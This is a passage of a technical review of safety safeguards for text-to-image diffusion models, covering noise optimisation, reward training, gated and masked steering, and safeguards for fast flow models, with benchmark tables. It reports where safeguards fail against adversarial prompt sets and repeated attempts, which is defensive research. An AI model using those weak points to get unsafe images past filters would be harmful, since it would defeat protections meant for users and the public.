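3. Otherwise, pass the gradient of the loss back through the whole 50-step run to the embedding and the noise.
4. Adjust both, generate the image again and return to step 1, for at most 25 rounds.

The search starts from the best of five random sets of noise. A second term in the loss keeps the adjusted noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because the model produces poor images from anything else.

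The embedding mostly determines what the image shows, and the noise mostly determines the details. Adjusting only the noise left 20% of the images flagged. Adjusting only the embedding left 3% flagged, but the CLIP score fell to 20.8. Adjusting both left 1% flagged and gave a CLIP score of 23.9.

Since Q16 also steered the search, Peng and colleagues used four vision-language models as a second judge and counted an image as unsafe if at least two of them objected. All the methods except PNO had ten attempts per prompt:

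| Method | Flagged by Q16 | Flagged by the second judge | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 43% | 31% | 27.3 |
| Negative prompt | 17% | 9% | 25.6 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 9% | 7% | 23.5 |
| PNO, large steps | 1% | 5% | 23.9 |
| PNO, small steps | 12% | 8% | 25.8 |

Measured by the second judge, PNO's lead over Safe Latent Diffusion was only two percentage points, or about seven images. The gap was larger on 50 adversarial violence prompts from Ring-A-Bell, where the second judge flagged 8% of PNO's images and 32% of Safe Latent Diffusion's. Q16 flagged 1% of the results when it steered the search itself and 10% when another classifier did. The difference roughly indicates how much of the headline figure comes from using the same classifier to steer the search and judge the results.

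The paper also compares PNO with having GPT-4o rewrite the prompt, which would be a much simpler safeguard. It reports an overall flagged rate of 5% for rewriting, but rates of 18% to 52% for the seven harm categories. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong.

More than 60% of the I2P prompts needed three rounds or fewer, which took under 20 seconds. The average time was about 25 seconds, close to best-of-ten, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single image. Harmless captions took almost no extra time because Q16 usually accepted the first image. On FLUX, a much larger model, memory use rose from about 35 GB to 68 GB.

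The search can fail in all 25 of its rounds, although Peng and colleagues describe the result as a guaranteed level of safety. On SDXL, another image generator, Q16 still flagged 15% of the final images. A service would have to withhold the image whenever the search failed. It would also need a different detector for nudity, since Q16 found only 26% of the explicit images in one of the paper's tests.

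### Training on the reward

*SafeDiffusion-R1*, from May 2026, uses the reward during training instead. Rewarding images for matching a prompt that asks for nudity would teach the model to produce more of it, so the method changes the text that the image has to match.

It uses HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences, to turn texts and images into vectors of length 1. The average vector for a few unsafe phrases, subtracted from the average for a few safe ones, gives a safety direction v. The reward for an image vector z and a prompt vector q depends on which side of that direction the prompt lies:

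- If q·v ≥ 0, the prompt counts as safe and the reward is z·q.
- If q·v < 0, the reward is z·q′, where q′ is q + 0.5·v rescaled to length 1.

In a two-dimensional example with v = (1, 0) and an unsafe prompt q = (−0.6, 0.8), the shifted target is q′ = (−0.12, 0.99). The shift lowers the score of an image that matches the prompt exactly from 1 to 0.87. It raises the score of an image at (0, 1), which keeps the rest of the prompt but drops the unsafe part, from 0.8 to 0.99, so the safer image now scores higher. The paper's pseudo-code shifts every prompt, while its equation shifts only the unsafe ones, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method.

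During training, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates 16 images for each prompt. The algorithm compares each image's reward with the average for the 16, then makes above-average images more likely and below-average ones less likely. The training prompts include about 1,900 on nudity and more than 7,100 harmless ones about objects, counts and positions.

The abstract reports 18% inappropriate images on I2P and 15 exposed body parts, but these figures come from two different models:

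| Model | Inappropriate images (Q16) | Exposed body parts (NudeNet) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.9% | 646 | 37.4 |
| Main version | 18.1% | 31 | 52.3 |
| Version with unsafe phrases only | 33.4% | 15 | 48.5 |

The main version reduced all seven kinds of harm, even though its unsafe training prompts concerned only nudity. The other version did better on nudity but only matched Safe Latent Diffusion on inappropriate images overall, at 33.7% in the same comparison. FID worsened for both versions. The paper attributes this to training on generated images and interprets it as a change in distribution rather than a decline in image quality. The GenEval score rose from 42% to 48%, but the harmless training prompts resembled GenEval's own. When training used only the nudity prompts, the score reached 44%.

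This training changes the model itself instead of adding a filter. Afterward, the user's prompt enters the model unaltered, and no detector runs during sampling. Images take no longer to generate, and copies of the modified model keep the protection, as with concept erasure. But covering a new harm could require another training run, and this one took about 72 GPU-hours. The training also stores its changes in small add-on matrices, with less than 0.3% as many parameters as the model. Unless a developer merges these into the main weights before releasing the model, users can leave them out.

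### When the reward goes up and the images get worse

Any of these methods can raise the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. This problem is called reward hacking or over-optimisation. *GARDO* (2025) defines it as occurring when a model does best on the available reward but worse on the true goal than the model it started from. In one of its examples, training on a reward for legible text damaged the rest of the image.

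*SafeDiffusion-R1* reports an experiment that simply penalised any resemblance to nudity prompts. The average nudity score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 91 to 167, and the model produced blurred, structureless pictures that matched no prompt.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in Janus-Pro, which is not a diffusion model. Under every reward they tried, training produced distortions such as duplicated limbs. They then collected 202 pairs of images, one distorted in this way and one not, and checked which image each reward scored higher. HPSv2, the model behind the reward in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, scored the undistorted image higher in 53% of the pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

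Developers have several ways to limit over-optimisation:

- **Staying close to the original model.** Training can include a penalty for moving away from it. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that this slows the problem down, but that runs with and without the penalty look similarly bad once they reach the same reward. The penalty in *SafeDiffusion-R1* compares each update with the previous version of the model, so it limits the speed of the drift more than the total distance.
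- **Stopping early.** PNO stops as soon as Q16 rates an image as more likely safe than not. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that early stopping in training avoids the collapse without removing its cause.
- **Combining rewards.** Hong and colleagues found that combining two existing rewards helped only partly. A new reward aimed at distortions raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 when added to HPSv2, though the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.
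- **Selecting instead of optimising.** Best-of-n can make any particular image at most n times as likely as before. If one output in a million fools the detector, best-of-four returns such an image at most four times in a million. A gradient search has no such limit and may head straight for it.

All of these methods still need a separate judge. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) steers with NudeNet, then regrades its images with LLaVA and GPT-4o. GPT-4o refused to score some of the unsafe images, and the paper counts every refusal as unsafe. Dropping those images would have made the safeguard look better than it was.

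## Setting when, where and how strongly to steer

A safeguard can spoil an image by steering too early, too strongly or over too much of it. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues published the first measurements of this damage, for the four settings of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They computed FID on 30,000 everyday captions and asked people to compare steered images with the originals. The last two columns give the share of judgements that rated the steered image as better or equal.

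| Setting | FID | Image quality | Match to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 14.43 | – | – |
| Weak | 15.81 | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| Medium | 16.90 | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| Strong | 18.28 | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Max | 18.76 | 63.6% | 60.6% |

As steering got stronger, FID got steadily worse, but people comparing two images at a time moved from indifference towards preferring the steered one. Both results can be true because FID worsens if steering changes what a whole set of images tends to show, even when each image is well made. Schramowski and colleagues suspect that people liked the steered images' more cheerful content, such as happy pets.

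The percentages also overstate how well the safeguard did, because "I am indifferent", one of the three possible answers, counted in its favour. If 28% of answers were indifferent and the rest split evenly, the safeguard would score 64% without being preferred.

FID may also rise more than these figures suggest. In *SP-Guard*, Yu and Moon (2025) ran the same model on 30,000 captions from the same collection. FID rose by 14.5 points, from 19.4 without a safeguard to 33.9 with SLD at Max, compared with a rise of 4.3 in the original paper.

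Neither test is very informative about borderline prompts, such as a classical nude, a breastfeeding mother or a wounded soldier, because everyday captions rarely come close to triggering a safeguard. If a safeguard left 99 harmless images alone and ruined the hundredth, its FID would hardly change, but an art teacher or a medical illustrator might get a ruined image every time. The more reliably a safeguard stays off when nothing is wrong, the less its score on harmless captions reflects the damage it does when it turns on.

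### Waiting until there is something to remove

Most requests to a public service are harmless, so the most useful control is often a threshold below which the safeguard does nothing. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* compares the direction in which the prompt pushes the image with the direction of the harm:

cos( ε(c) − ε(∅), ε(h) − ε(∅) ) > τ

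Here h is the average embedding of a few general phrases, such as "nudity" and "naked body". Once the similarity passes τ, steering starts and continues for the rest of the run.

The paper tested this gate on 60 prompts from each of the seven categories in Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), counting an image as a success if Qwen3-VL labeled it "safe" or "partial". Removing the gate lowered average success from 73.6% to 63.8% and the CLIP score from 0.255 to 0.240. Steering less often can raise the success rate because an image that has collapsed into something irrelevant counts as a failure. But the gate didn't change success on sexual content, which stayed at 98.3%, and it lowered success on illegal activity from 51.7% to 46.7%.

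A gate is least reliable in the first few steps. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) maps where nudity is forming and skips steering whenever the map covers 80% or more of the image, because this usually means that no object has formed yet. SP-Guard only measures during the first 10 of its 50 steps.

Steering can also start too late. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that some prompts make the model reproduce an unsafe image it has memorised. The image is then set within the first few steps, sometimes fewer than five, so later steering has little effect. No start time suits both these prompts and ordinary ones, so a service still needs to filter finished images.

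### Confining the push to part of the picture

A mask limits steering to the cells of the latent where harmful content is forming. The mask can come from the network's cross-attention between words and image regions. When Li, Zhang and colleagues mapped the regions linked to "nude person", the map also included parts of the background and a cat, presumably because a cat wears no clothes.

They fixed this by adjusting the embedding of the phrase until its map matched hand-checkable masks on eight generated images, five with nudity and three safe ones that included cats and dogs. The adjusted embedding also worked on images it had not seen, and the map from a single step was enough to find the nudity. Eight images is very few for building a detector, though this one covers only one harm.

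*Example-Based Spatial Guidance* divides each harm into "families". Violence, for example, includes blood, weapons and physical fighting. The method finds each family's regions using both words and example pictures, then assigns every cell to the family that matches it best. It also gives the sampler somewhere to go, by pairing each family with a safe counterpart:

ε̃ = ε(CFG) + s·Σ M(f)·[ε(safe f) − ε(harm f)]

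The sum runs over the families f, where M(f) is the mask for family f and ε(CFG) is the ordinary guided prediction. "Naked body" is paired with "clothed body", and "blood splatter" with "clean scene".

Merging the families into a single direction lowered average success from 73.6% to 67.6%. Using only words to find regions gave 65.0%, and using only pictures gave 65.7%. Removing pictures lowered success most for self-harm, from 58.3% to 35.0%, and removing words lowered it most for harassment, from 63.3% to 40.0%.

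Even the full method succeeded on only 46.7% of the prompts for illegal activity. A mask suits harms that occupy a definite area, but a picture of a drug deal might show two clothed people and a small packet, with no single region that makes it harmful.

### ASCG: a gate and a mask together

Kil and colleagues published Adaptive Spatial Classifier Guidance (ASCG) in November 2026. They trained its noisy-latent classifier on 6,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1,500 in each of four classes: ordinary objects, clothed people, nude people, and clothed people with artificial colour damage. The last class helps the classifier tell a safe picture from a damaged one.

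Each sampling step goes as follows:

1. Run the classifier and map its evidence for nudity with Grad-CAM. This technique weights the classifier's internal feature maps by their effect on the nudity score, adds them up and keeps the positive part.
2. Average the map to get one number, s̄, and compare it with the training images: P = Φ((s̄ − μ)/σ). Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for those images, and Φ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. If P is 0.1 or less, take an ordinary step.
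3. Otherwise, convert each cell of the map in a similar way and mark the cells that reach a second threshold.
4. Compute the gradient g = ∇log p(safe) − λ·∇log p(harm).
5. Multiply g by a large weight in the marked cells and a small weight elsewhere, then subtract bₜ times the result from the predicted noise.

The gate matters because of step 4. If λ is 1, g is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' raw scores. Unlike the push from Bayes' rule, this push has no factor that shrinks as the image becomes safe, so the gate has to turn it off.

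But a threshold of 0.1 is very permissive. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 90% of images like those used to compute μ and σ will pass it. If those images include all four classes, the gate is open most of the time. ASCG's FID on harmless captions, measured against the unprotected model's own images, is 9.96. SAFREE, which has no gate, scores 8.96, so the gate gives ASCG no visible advantage on harmless captions.

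Kil and colleagues lower the second threshold as sampling proceeds and describe the result as more localised steering. But for a given map, a lower threshold marks more cells, so anyone copying the method should check the masks by eye.

The ablation tests the gate and the mask separately. These are success rates on three adversarial prompt sets, again counting "partial" images as successes:

| Steering | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiffAtk (142) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000) |
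|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.215 | 0.556 | 0.228 |
| Whole image, every step | 0.646 | 0.866 | 0.531 |
| Gate only | 0.671 | 0.845 | 0.525 |
| Mask only | 0.747 | 0.852 | 0.555 |
| Gate and mask | 0.835 | 0.887 | 0.590 |

On Ring-A-Bell, the two controls together raise the success rate from 64.6% to 83.5%, or 15 more images out of 79, and full nudity falls from 30% to 9%. The gain is only six percentage points on MMA-Diffusion, which has more than ten times as many prompts, and three images on UnlearnDiffAtk. The gate alone makes almost no difference on any set.

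The mask's contribution is hard to interpret because the mask also changes the steering strength. Marked cells get their own, larger weight, and the paper doesn't state the weights. Some of the gain may therefore come from steering the marked cells more strongly rather than from leaving the rest of the picture alone.

The unprotected model's success rate is also uncertain. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance*, from largely the same team, reports it as 0.456 on the same 79 prompts, although its figures for SLD and several erasure methods match ASCG's exactly. With that baseline, ASCG's benefit is 38 points instead of 62. The comparison between the gate and the mask doesn't depend on the baseline.

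### Matching the strength to the prompt

SLD caps its weight at 1 for every prompt. Yu and Moon argue that this cap makes the steering too weak for the worst prompts, and that the Max setting spreads the steering over the whole image. In some of their examples, Max replaced an unsafe image with a different unsafe image.

SP-Guard first estimates how risky the prompt is. For each harmful concept, it averages the similarity between the prompt's direction and the concept's direction over the first 10 steps, and the highest average becomes the risk score P. From then on the weight is:

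μ = λ(t)·max(0, P)·M

M is zero except in the 10% of the latent's elements where the harm's direction is largest. In those elements, M is 1 plus the size of the local similarity between prompt and harm. The factor λ(t) starts at 4 and drops to 1 in the later steps to avoid visual artefacts.

When the risk score and local similarity are both 0.6, the early weight is 4 × 0.6 × 1.6 = 3.84, nearly four times SLD's cap. When both are 0.1, it is 0.44. The formula uses the absolute value of the local similarity, which looks like a mistake because a region where the prompt points directly away from the harm gets as much extra weight as one where it points towards it.

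Yu and Moon judged safety by averaging the outputs of four classifiers. They used LPIPS to measure how much images generated from I2P prompts differ from the unprotected model's, and calculated FID on images generated from harmless captions.

| Method | Unsafe on I2P | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 25.2% | – | 19.4 |
| SLD Medium | 15.3% | 0.34 | 22.5 |
| SLD Strong | 11.6% | 0.45 | 25.8 |
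| SLD Max | 10.0% | 0.56 | 33.9 |
| SP-Guard | 11.2% | 0.39 | 20.8 |

SP-Guard is about as safe as SLD Strong on this test and degrades images much less. Its low FID is expected, since it barely steers when the risk score is near zero. Its smaller LPIPS is better evidence that the pictures it does change stay close to the originals.

Detect-and-Guide sets the strength from the picture instead of the prompt, by multiplying an area scale by a confidence scale. The area scale is five times the share of the picture that an unsafe object covers, so an object filling 40% of the picture gets 2 and one filling 2% gets 0.1. The confidence scale runs from 1 to 5 according to the map's value in each cell. The paper's appendix gives its formula as max(Â/0.01, 5), where Â is the map's value, but capping the scale at 5 requires min instead of max. SLD's paper contains the same error.

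Li, Zhang and colleagues added their mask and scales to SLD and to SEGA, an earlier method that steers only where a concept's direction is largest. FID again compares images generated from harmless captions with images from the unprotected model.

| Method | Reduction in exposed body parts | FID |
|---|---|---|
| SLD Strong | 81% | 41.1 |
| SLD Strong with mask and scales | 98% | 28.0 |
| SEGA | 86% | 33.5 |
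| SEGA with mask and scales | 92% | 23.7 |
| The same, without the area scale | 97% | 38.6 |
| The same, without the confidence scale | 54% | 15.9 |

The first two rows are the best evidence in this section that careful placement can improve both safety and quality. The last three show an ordinary trade-off between the two. Removing the area scale makes the method safer but harms quality more, because small objects then also get a strong push. Li, Zhang and colleagues justify the weaker push on small objects by observing that small figures tend to form late and are easier to remove. Operators concerned about small but explicit details might still prefer to leave out the area scale.

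### A rule for choosing the correction

*Decoupled Safety Control*, from October 2026, is an add-on for safeguards such as SLD and SAFREE. At each step it chooses among three routes. The suppressive route adds a full correction against the harm. The balanced route adds that correction after removing part of the component that would also weaken the prompt's legitimate content. The release route leaves the original safeguard's step unchanged.

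The method calculates four numbers for each of the first two routes:

- **Pressure:** how well the correction agrees with the evidence of harm.
- **Preservation:** how well the direction that keeps the prompt's content agrees with the evidence for that content. It must be at least 0.80.
- **Leakage:** how far the correction overlaps with the direction that keeps the prompt's content. It must be at most 0.56.
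- **Support:** the share of the image or text that the correction covers. It must be at least 0.08.

The method takes the route with the most pressure among those that meet all three limits. If neither route meets them, it releases. On the balanced route, it removes a share of the overlap equal to the leakage divided by 0.56, so it removes half the overlap when the leakage is 0.28. After 72% of the steps, the correction fades by up to 85%.

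According to the paper, older safeguards fail when harmful and harmless content are entangled. But when the two are most entangled, with leakage above 0.56 on both routes, the add-on does nothing and the older safeguard acts alone.

With SAFREE on MMA-Diffusion, the attack success rate fell from 0.601 to 0.167. Replacing the routing rule with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the rate to 0.452, and replacing the control of strength and fading raised it to 0.492. On harmless captions, FID improved from 25.3 to 21.0 with SAFREE and from 36.5 to 32.7 with SLD, while the CLIP score fell by about 0.6 with both. The images therefore looked more realistic but matched their captions slightly less well.

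The paper chose its limits on a separate set of prompts and used the same limits for every benchmark, so they are less likely to have been tuned to the tests. It was released without code, so a developer would have to implement the method from the equations.

### Signs that the settings are wrong

| What appears | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Images that have nothing to do with the prompt | Too much strength, or too many harms in one direction | Lower the strength; separate the harms |
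| Neon patches or oversaturated colours | Strength close to the point of collapse | Lower the strength or the momentum |
| A different person or layout | Steering too early or over too wide an area | Start later; tighten the mask |
| A fine texture over the picture | Gradients that fool the classifier | Average the gradients; stop steering earlier |
| Leftover harm | A late gate, a gap in the mask or a memorised image | Look at the gate and mask first, then the strength |

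Kil and colleagues report that colour damage often appears before an image collapses completely, so it is a useful early warning. With SLD, Schramowski and colleagues saw significant artefacts when momentum exceeded 0.5.

Removing several harms at once can also cause collapse. In the tests of *Example-Based Spatial Guidance*, SAFREE's average success fell from 54.5% when removing one harm at a time to 41.9% when removing all seven together, largely because its images stopped showing anything relevant. The paper's own method, which keeps the harms separate, fell from 73.6% to 73.1%.

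Raising the strength won't remove leftover harmful content if the mask missed the harmful region or the gate never opened. It will only do more damage elsewhere.

### What steering costs to run

These timings come from different machines, so only the ratios are comparable. Each ratio is relative to the unprotected model, except Decoupled Safety Control's, which is relative to SAFREE.

| Method | Without | With | Ratio |
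|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled Safety Control | 4.94 s | 5.10 s | 1.03 |
| SLD | 15.8 s per batch | 22.7 s | 1.4 |
| Modular Energy Steering with CLIP | 4.0 s | 6.7 s | 1.7 |
| Modular Energy Steering with a vision-language model | 4.0 s | 10.3 s | 2.6 |
| Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG) | 15.8 s per batch | 23.9 to 50.8 s | 1.5 to 3.2 |
| Example-based spatial guidance | – | – | 5.3 |

Example-based guidance is slow because every step after the gate opens needs two extra predictions per family, or eight for four families. Taking fewer steps can recover much of the time. The paper reports that with 10 steps instead of 50, example-based guidance still matched or beat the other steering methods at 50 steps and ran more than three times as fast.

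Memory can be the tighter limit. STG raises the memory needed for four images from 8.2 GB to 45.4 GB. In half precision it still needs 22.8 GB, which barely fits on a 24 GB graphics card. Methods that only combine the model's own predictions avoid this problem.

A gate protects quality more than it saves time, since the check has to run on every request. If a vision-language model checks a decoded image at every step, it slows down harmless requests too.

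### A tuning procedure

1. **Write the policy first.** List the harms and decide whether "partial" images are acceptable. Choose a judge that plays no part in the steering. Qwen3-VL agreed with people on 93% of images for sexual content but only 70% for harassment, according to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance*, so some harms need more human checking than others.
2. **Collect harmful, borderline and harmless prompts.** The borderline set should come from people who would be annoyed by a mistake, such as artists, nurses and swimwear sellers. Put half of each set aside for the final test. Generate every image without steering and save the seeds.
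3. **Set the gate with steering turned off.** Record the detector's score at each step and choose the threshold from the false alarms on harmless and borderline prompts. If 300 independent prompts give no false alarm, the true rate is probably below 1%.
4. **Look at the masks.** Check them on half-formed pictures at several steps, including pictures with small figures, several people and animals.
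5. **Raise the strength slowly, one harm at a time.** Stop at the lowest value that meets the policy. The best values can differ widely: example-based guidance used 7.5 for self-harm and 30 for harassment on the same model.
6. **Adjust the start and the end.** Starting after 5 to 10 of 50 steps is a reasonable first guess for steering away from words. Fade the push over roughly the last quarter of the run, then check that the harm hasn't returned.
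7. **Turn off each control in turn.** If the gate or the mask makes no difference on a few hundred prompts, remove it. It adds computation and another setting that someone can get wrong.
8. **Freeze everything and run the final test once.** Report the borderline prompts separately, compare each image with its unsteered version, and have people label a sample. Record the time and peak memory as well. A new model, sampler or number of steps means starting again from step 3.

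## Fast and flow-based image models

Most of the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was released in 2022. Newer generators predict something other than noise, process the prompt differently and often generate an image in a few steps. Each of these changes can break a safeguard.

| Model | Released | Network predicts | Usual steps | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2022 | Noise | 50 | Classifier-free guidance (CFG), two predictions per step |
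| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | Velocity | 28 | CFG, two predictions per step |
| FLUX Dev | 2024 | Velocity | 50 | The scale is an input to the network, one prediction per step |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, FLUX Schnell | 2024 | Velocity | 4 | Built into the weights, one prediction per step |

### Velocity instead of noise

A flow-matching model trains on straight lines between a picture x₀ and pure noise x₁:

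xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

The velocity along this line is x₁ − x₀, which points from the picture to the noise. The network learns to predict its average value for a given xₜ, and the sampler moves the opposite way. Subtracting t·(x₁ − x₀) from xₜ leaves exactly x₀, so the clean estimate is:

x̂₀ = xₜ − t·v

Like the noise-based version, this estimate is blurry early in sampling. A safeguard that runs a detector on the clean estimate needs only this one line changed. Negative guidance also carries over in principle. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds an unsafe direction from Stable Diffusion 3's velocity predictions for different texts and subtracts that direction from the velocity.

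The text encoder is a bigger obstacle for some methods. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's encoder, while FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use T5, a language model whose vector for each word depends heavily on the rest of the sentence. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* compared the embeddings of prompts about nudity and found that they form a tight cluster in CLIP but spread out in many directions in T5. This spread makes it harder to remove nudity from the embedding, which is what SAFREE tries to do. On an 8-step version of FLUX, SAFREE lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on Ring-A-Bell only from 0.658 to 0.646. SAFREE did better on Stable Diffusion 3, where Tan and colleagues list an ASR of 0.620 without it and 0.430 with it. Stable Diffusion 3 also has two CLIP encoders alongside T5, which may explain some of the difference.

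### Are fast models less safe?

Developers make few-step models by distillation, training a "student" to reproduce in one to eight steps what a slower "teacher" does in many. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, tested three students, each running in four steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo is a student of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Ziv and Sharif trained the second, FLUX SCFM, from FLUX Dev themselves to have another pair with a known teacher. The third, FLUX Schnell, has an undisclosed teacher.

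They ran 1,000 explicit prompts and counted the images in which NudeNet found nudity. The table also shows the best result from earlier concept erasure methods and the result from their own erasure method, DICE.

| Model | No safeguard | Best earlier erasure | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 24.3% | 8.2% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 32.3% | 15.0% | 3.2% |
| FLUX Dev | 25.6% | 5.7% | – |
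| FLUX SCFM | 32.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| FLUX Schnell | 23.5% | 16.1% | 4.6% |

The two students with a known teacher, FLUX SCFM and Turbo, each produced about a third more nudity than their teachers, FLUX Dev and Large. FLUX Schnell produced slightly less than FLUX Dev, but FLUX Dev may not be its teacher. The results for violence are mixed. Q16 flagged more of FLUX SCFM's images than FLUX Dev's (60% against 55%), but fewer of Turbo's than Large's (56% against 62%).

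It isn't clear why the students produce more nudity. Taking fewer steps has some effect, since cutting FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16 raised its rate from 25.6% to 28.1%. Cutting Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 28 steps to 16 barely changed its rate. Explicit training images are an unlikely cause for FLUX SCFM, because Ziv and Sharif filtered them out before distilling it. Guidance may also contribute, because a higher scale makes a model follow an explicit prompt more closely, and they ran FLUX SCFM at a scale of 5 and FLUX Dev at 3.5.

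Ziv and Sharif offer two reasons why erasure works badly on student models. First, the heavily distilled models are fragile. The same small change to the latent alters the predicted velocity 1.8 times as much in Turbo as in Large, and 4.8 times as much in Schnell as in FLUX Dev. For FLUX SCFM, which is more lightly distilled, the ratio is about 1.

The second reason is that the direction many erasure methods push against, which is the difference between the model's predictions for "nudity" and for a blank prompt, differs between distilled models and their teachers. In Turbo, this direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the teacher's, and in Schnell it has only 0.07 with FLUX Dev's. It is also up to five times as long. The paper mainly attributes this to the guidance that distillation builds into the weights, but one of its experiments counts against that explanation. When an erasure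 method was trained on FLUX SCFM with guidance turned off, which should have given a cleaner direction, nudity rose from 16% to 26%.

The experiments cover only changes to the weights. But Safe Latent Diffusion and its successors steer with the same difference between predictions, so they will have the same problem if that difference really is distorted in fast models.

### What DICE achieves

DICE trains a small add-on to the weights, which takes about five minutes on one high-end graphics processor. One term in the training loss pushes the model's prediction for a nude subject away from nudity, a second reduces the network's attention to the word "nude", and a third keeps the edited model close to the original student. Ordinary erasure methods often train on latents from the model's own run, and much of a four-step run is at the high noise levels where students are most fragile. DICE instead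 makes its training latents by mixing a finished picture with noise in evenly spread proportions.

DICE's lead over earlier methods is large for Turbo and Schnell and smaller for FLUX SCFM. Quality on harmless prompts fell only slightly in all three. The results are much less favourable with a second detector, the safety checker that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion, which still flagged 43% of Turbo's images after DICE, down from 66%. The two detectors clearly differ in what they flag as unsafe, and the paper has no human labels to show which is more accurate.

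Repeated attempts also help an attacker. With five images per prompt, NudeNet detected nudity at least once for 12% to 19% of the prompts, depending on the model. On Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts, DICE reduced NudeNet's detection rate from 73% to 12% for Turbo, but only from 85% to 32% for Schnell.

### Steering in four to eight steps

Most steering methods make many small corrections, but a four-step run has room for very few. Safety-Guided Flow, for example, normally acts only in the first 20% of a run, so it never acts in a four-step run. Applying it throughout the run requires larger corrections, which are more likely to spoil the image.

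*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* proposes VESFLOW, which adds a safety gradient to the velocity. In a flow-matching model, adding a term to the score changes the velocity by −t/(1 − t) times that term. Let g be a classifier's probability that the clean estimate is harmful. The safety term is then the gradient of log(1 − g), and the edited velocity is:

ṽ = v + λ·[t/(1 − t)]·∇g(x̂₀) / (1 − g(x̂₀))

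The sign is positive because the sampler moves against the velocity. The last fraction is the same guidance term that Bayes' rule gives for noise-predicting models, so it vanishes when the image is clearly safe. VESFLOW takes the gradient with respect to the clean estimate, which avoids compute-heavy backpropagation through the generator.

Editing the velocity also corrects the sampler's path, because each step moves the latent by the velocity times the step length, although the paper presents the two as alternatives. VESFLOW's main distinguishing feature is the factor t/(1 − t), which makes the early push very strong. The factor is infinite at t = 1, where sampling starts, so the method caps it. With the two caps tested, the factor in the first step is about 50 or 17, compared with about 1 halfway through.

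Most of the benefit on FLUX comes from steering at the first step. Steering only at the later steps lowers the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 0.646 to 0.582, while including the first step lowers it to 0.266. Steering this early would be an odd choice for an ordinary model, because its first clean estimate shows almost nothing. A few-step model must form most of the picture in its first prediction, so its early estimate is probably sharper.

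The main tests use FLUX.1-lite, a smaller version of FLUX, and a MeanFlow model distilled from it. FLUX.1-lite runs in 8 steps and the MeanFlow model in 4. A MeanFlow model predicts the average velocity over a step, which makes large steps more accurate. The figures are ASRs, measured with NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for violence. In the table, Ring stands for Ring-A-Bell and MMA for MMA-Diffusion.

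| Method | FLUX: Ring, nudity | FLUX: MMA, nudity | FLUX: Ring, violence | MeanFlow: Ring, nudity | MeanFlow: MMA, nudity | MeanFlow: Ring, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.646 | 0.665 | 0.824 | 0.709 | 0.417 | 0.808 |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 0.722 | 0.632 | 0.884 | 0.658 | 0.330 | 0.760 |
| Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG) | 0.658 | 0.675 | 0.488 | 0.671 | 0.403 | 0.760 |
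| Differential Vector Erasure | 0.291 | 0.185 | 0.176 | 0.570 | 0.331 | 0.688 |
| ESD (erasure) | 0.595 | 0.370 | 0.352 | 0.671 | 0.287 | 0.484 |
| EraseAnything (erasure) | 0.608 | 0.660 | 0.824 | 0.570 | 0.250 | 0.460 |
| VESFLOW | 0.266 | 0.052 | 0.428 | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.496 |

For nudity, VESFLOW has the lowest ASR in all four columns, and it was graded by a different classifier from the one it used for steering. For violence, it does worse than Differential Vector Erasure and ESD on FLUX, and worse than both erasure methods on MeanFlow. The violence experiments reused the settings tuned for nudity, which may partly explain this.

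Differential Vector Erasure steers towards a safe word such as "dressed", and at the strength used here it tends to lose the prompt's content altogether. On the nudity prompts, a model of human preferences rated its images as matching the text about as badly as unrelated photographs did. EraseAnything looks nearly useless on FLUX, but the comparison uses a gentler version because the usual training ruined FLUX.1-lite's images. Ziv and Sharif found that EraseAnything cut nudity from 26% to 8% on FLUX Dev.

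VESFLOW barely changes FID on harmless captions (62.1, against 62.3 without it), partly because a prompt filter turns on the steering only when the text resembles a list of unsafe words. Without the filter, at the same settings, FID is 63.6, so the steering itself does little damage. The filter also saves time, since an image takes 0.96 seconds without steering and 2.16 seconds with it. But like other prompt filters, it can miss unsafe prompts that don't resemble the words on its list.

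### A negative prompt for models without guidance

Negative prompts usually depend on CFG, which works badly on few-step models. In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) forced CFG onto Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, with a prompt for a Canadian winter landscape and "lake" as the negative prompt. The image still contained a lake, and its colours were badly oversaturated.

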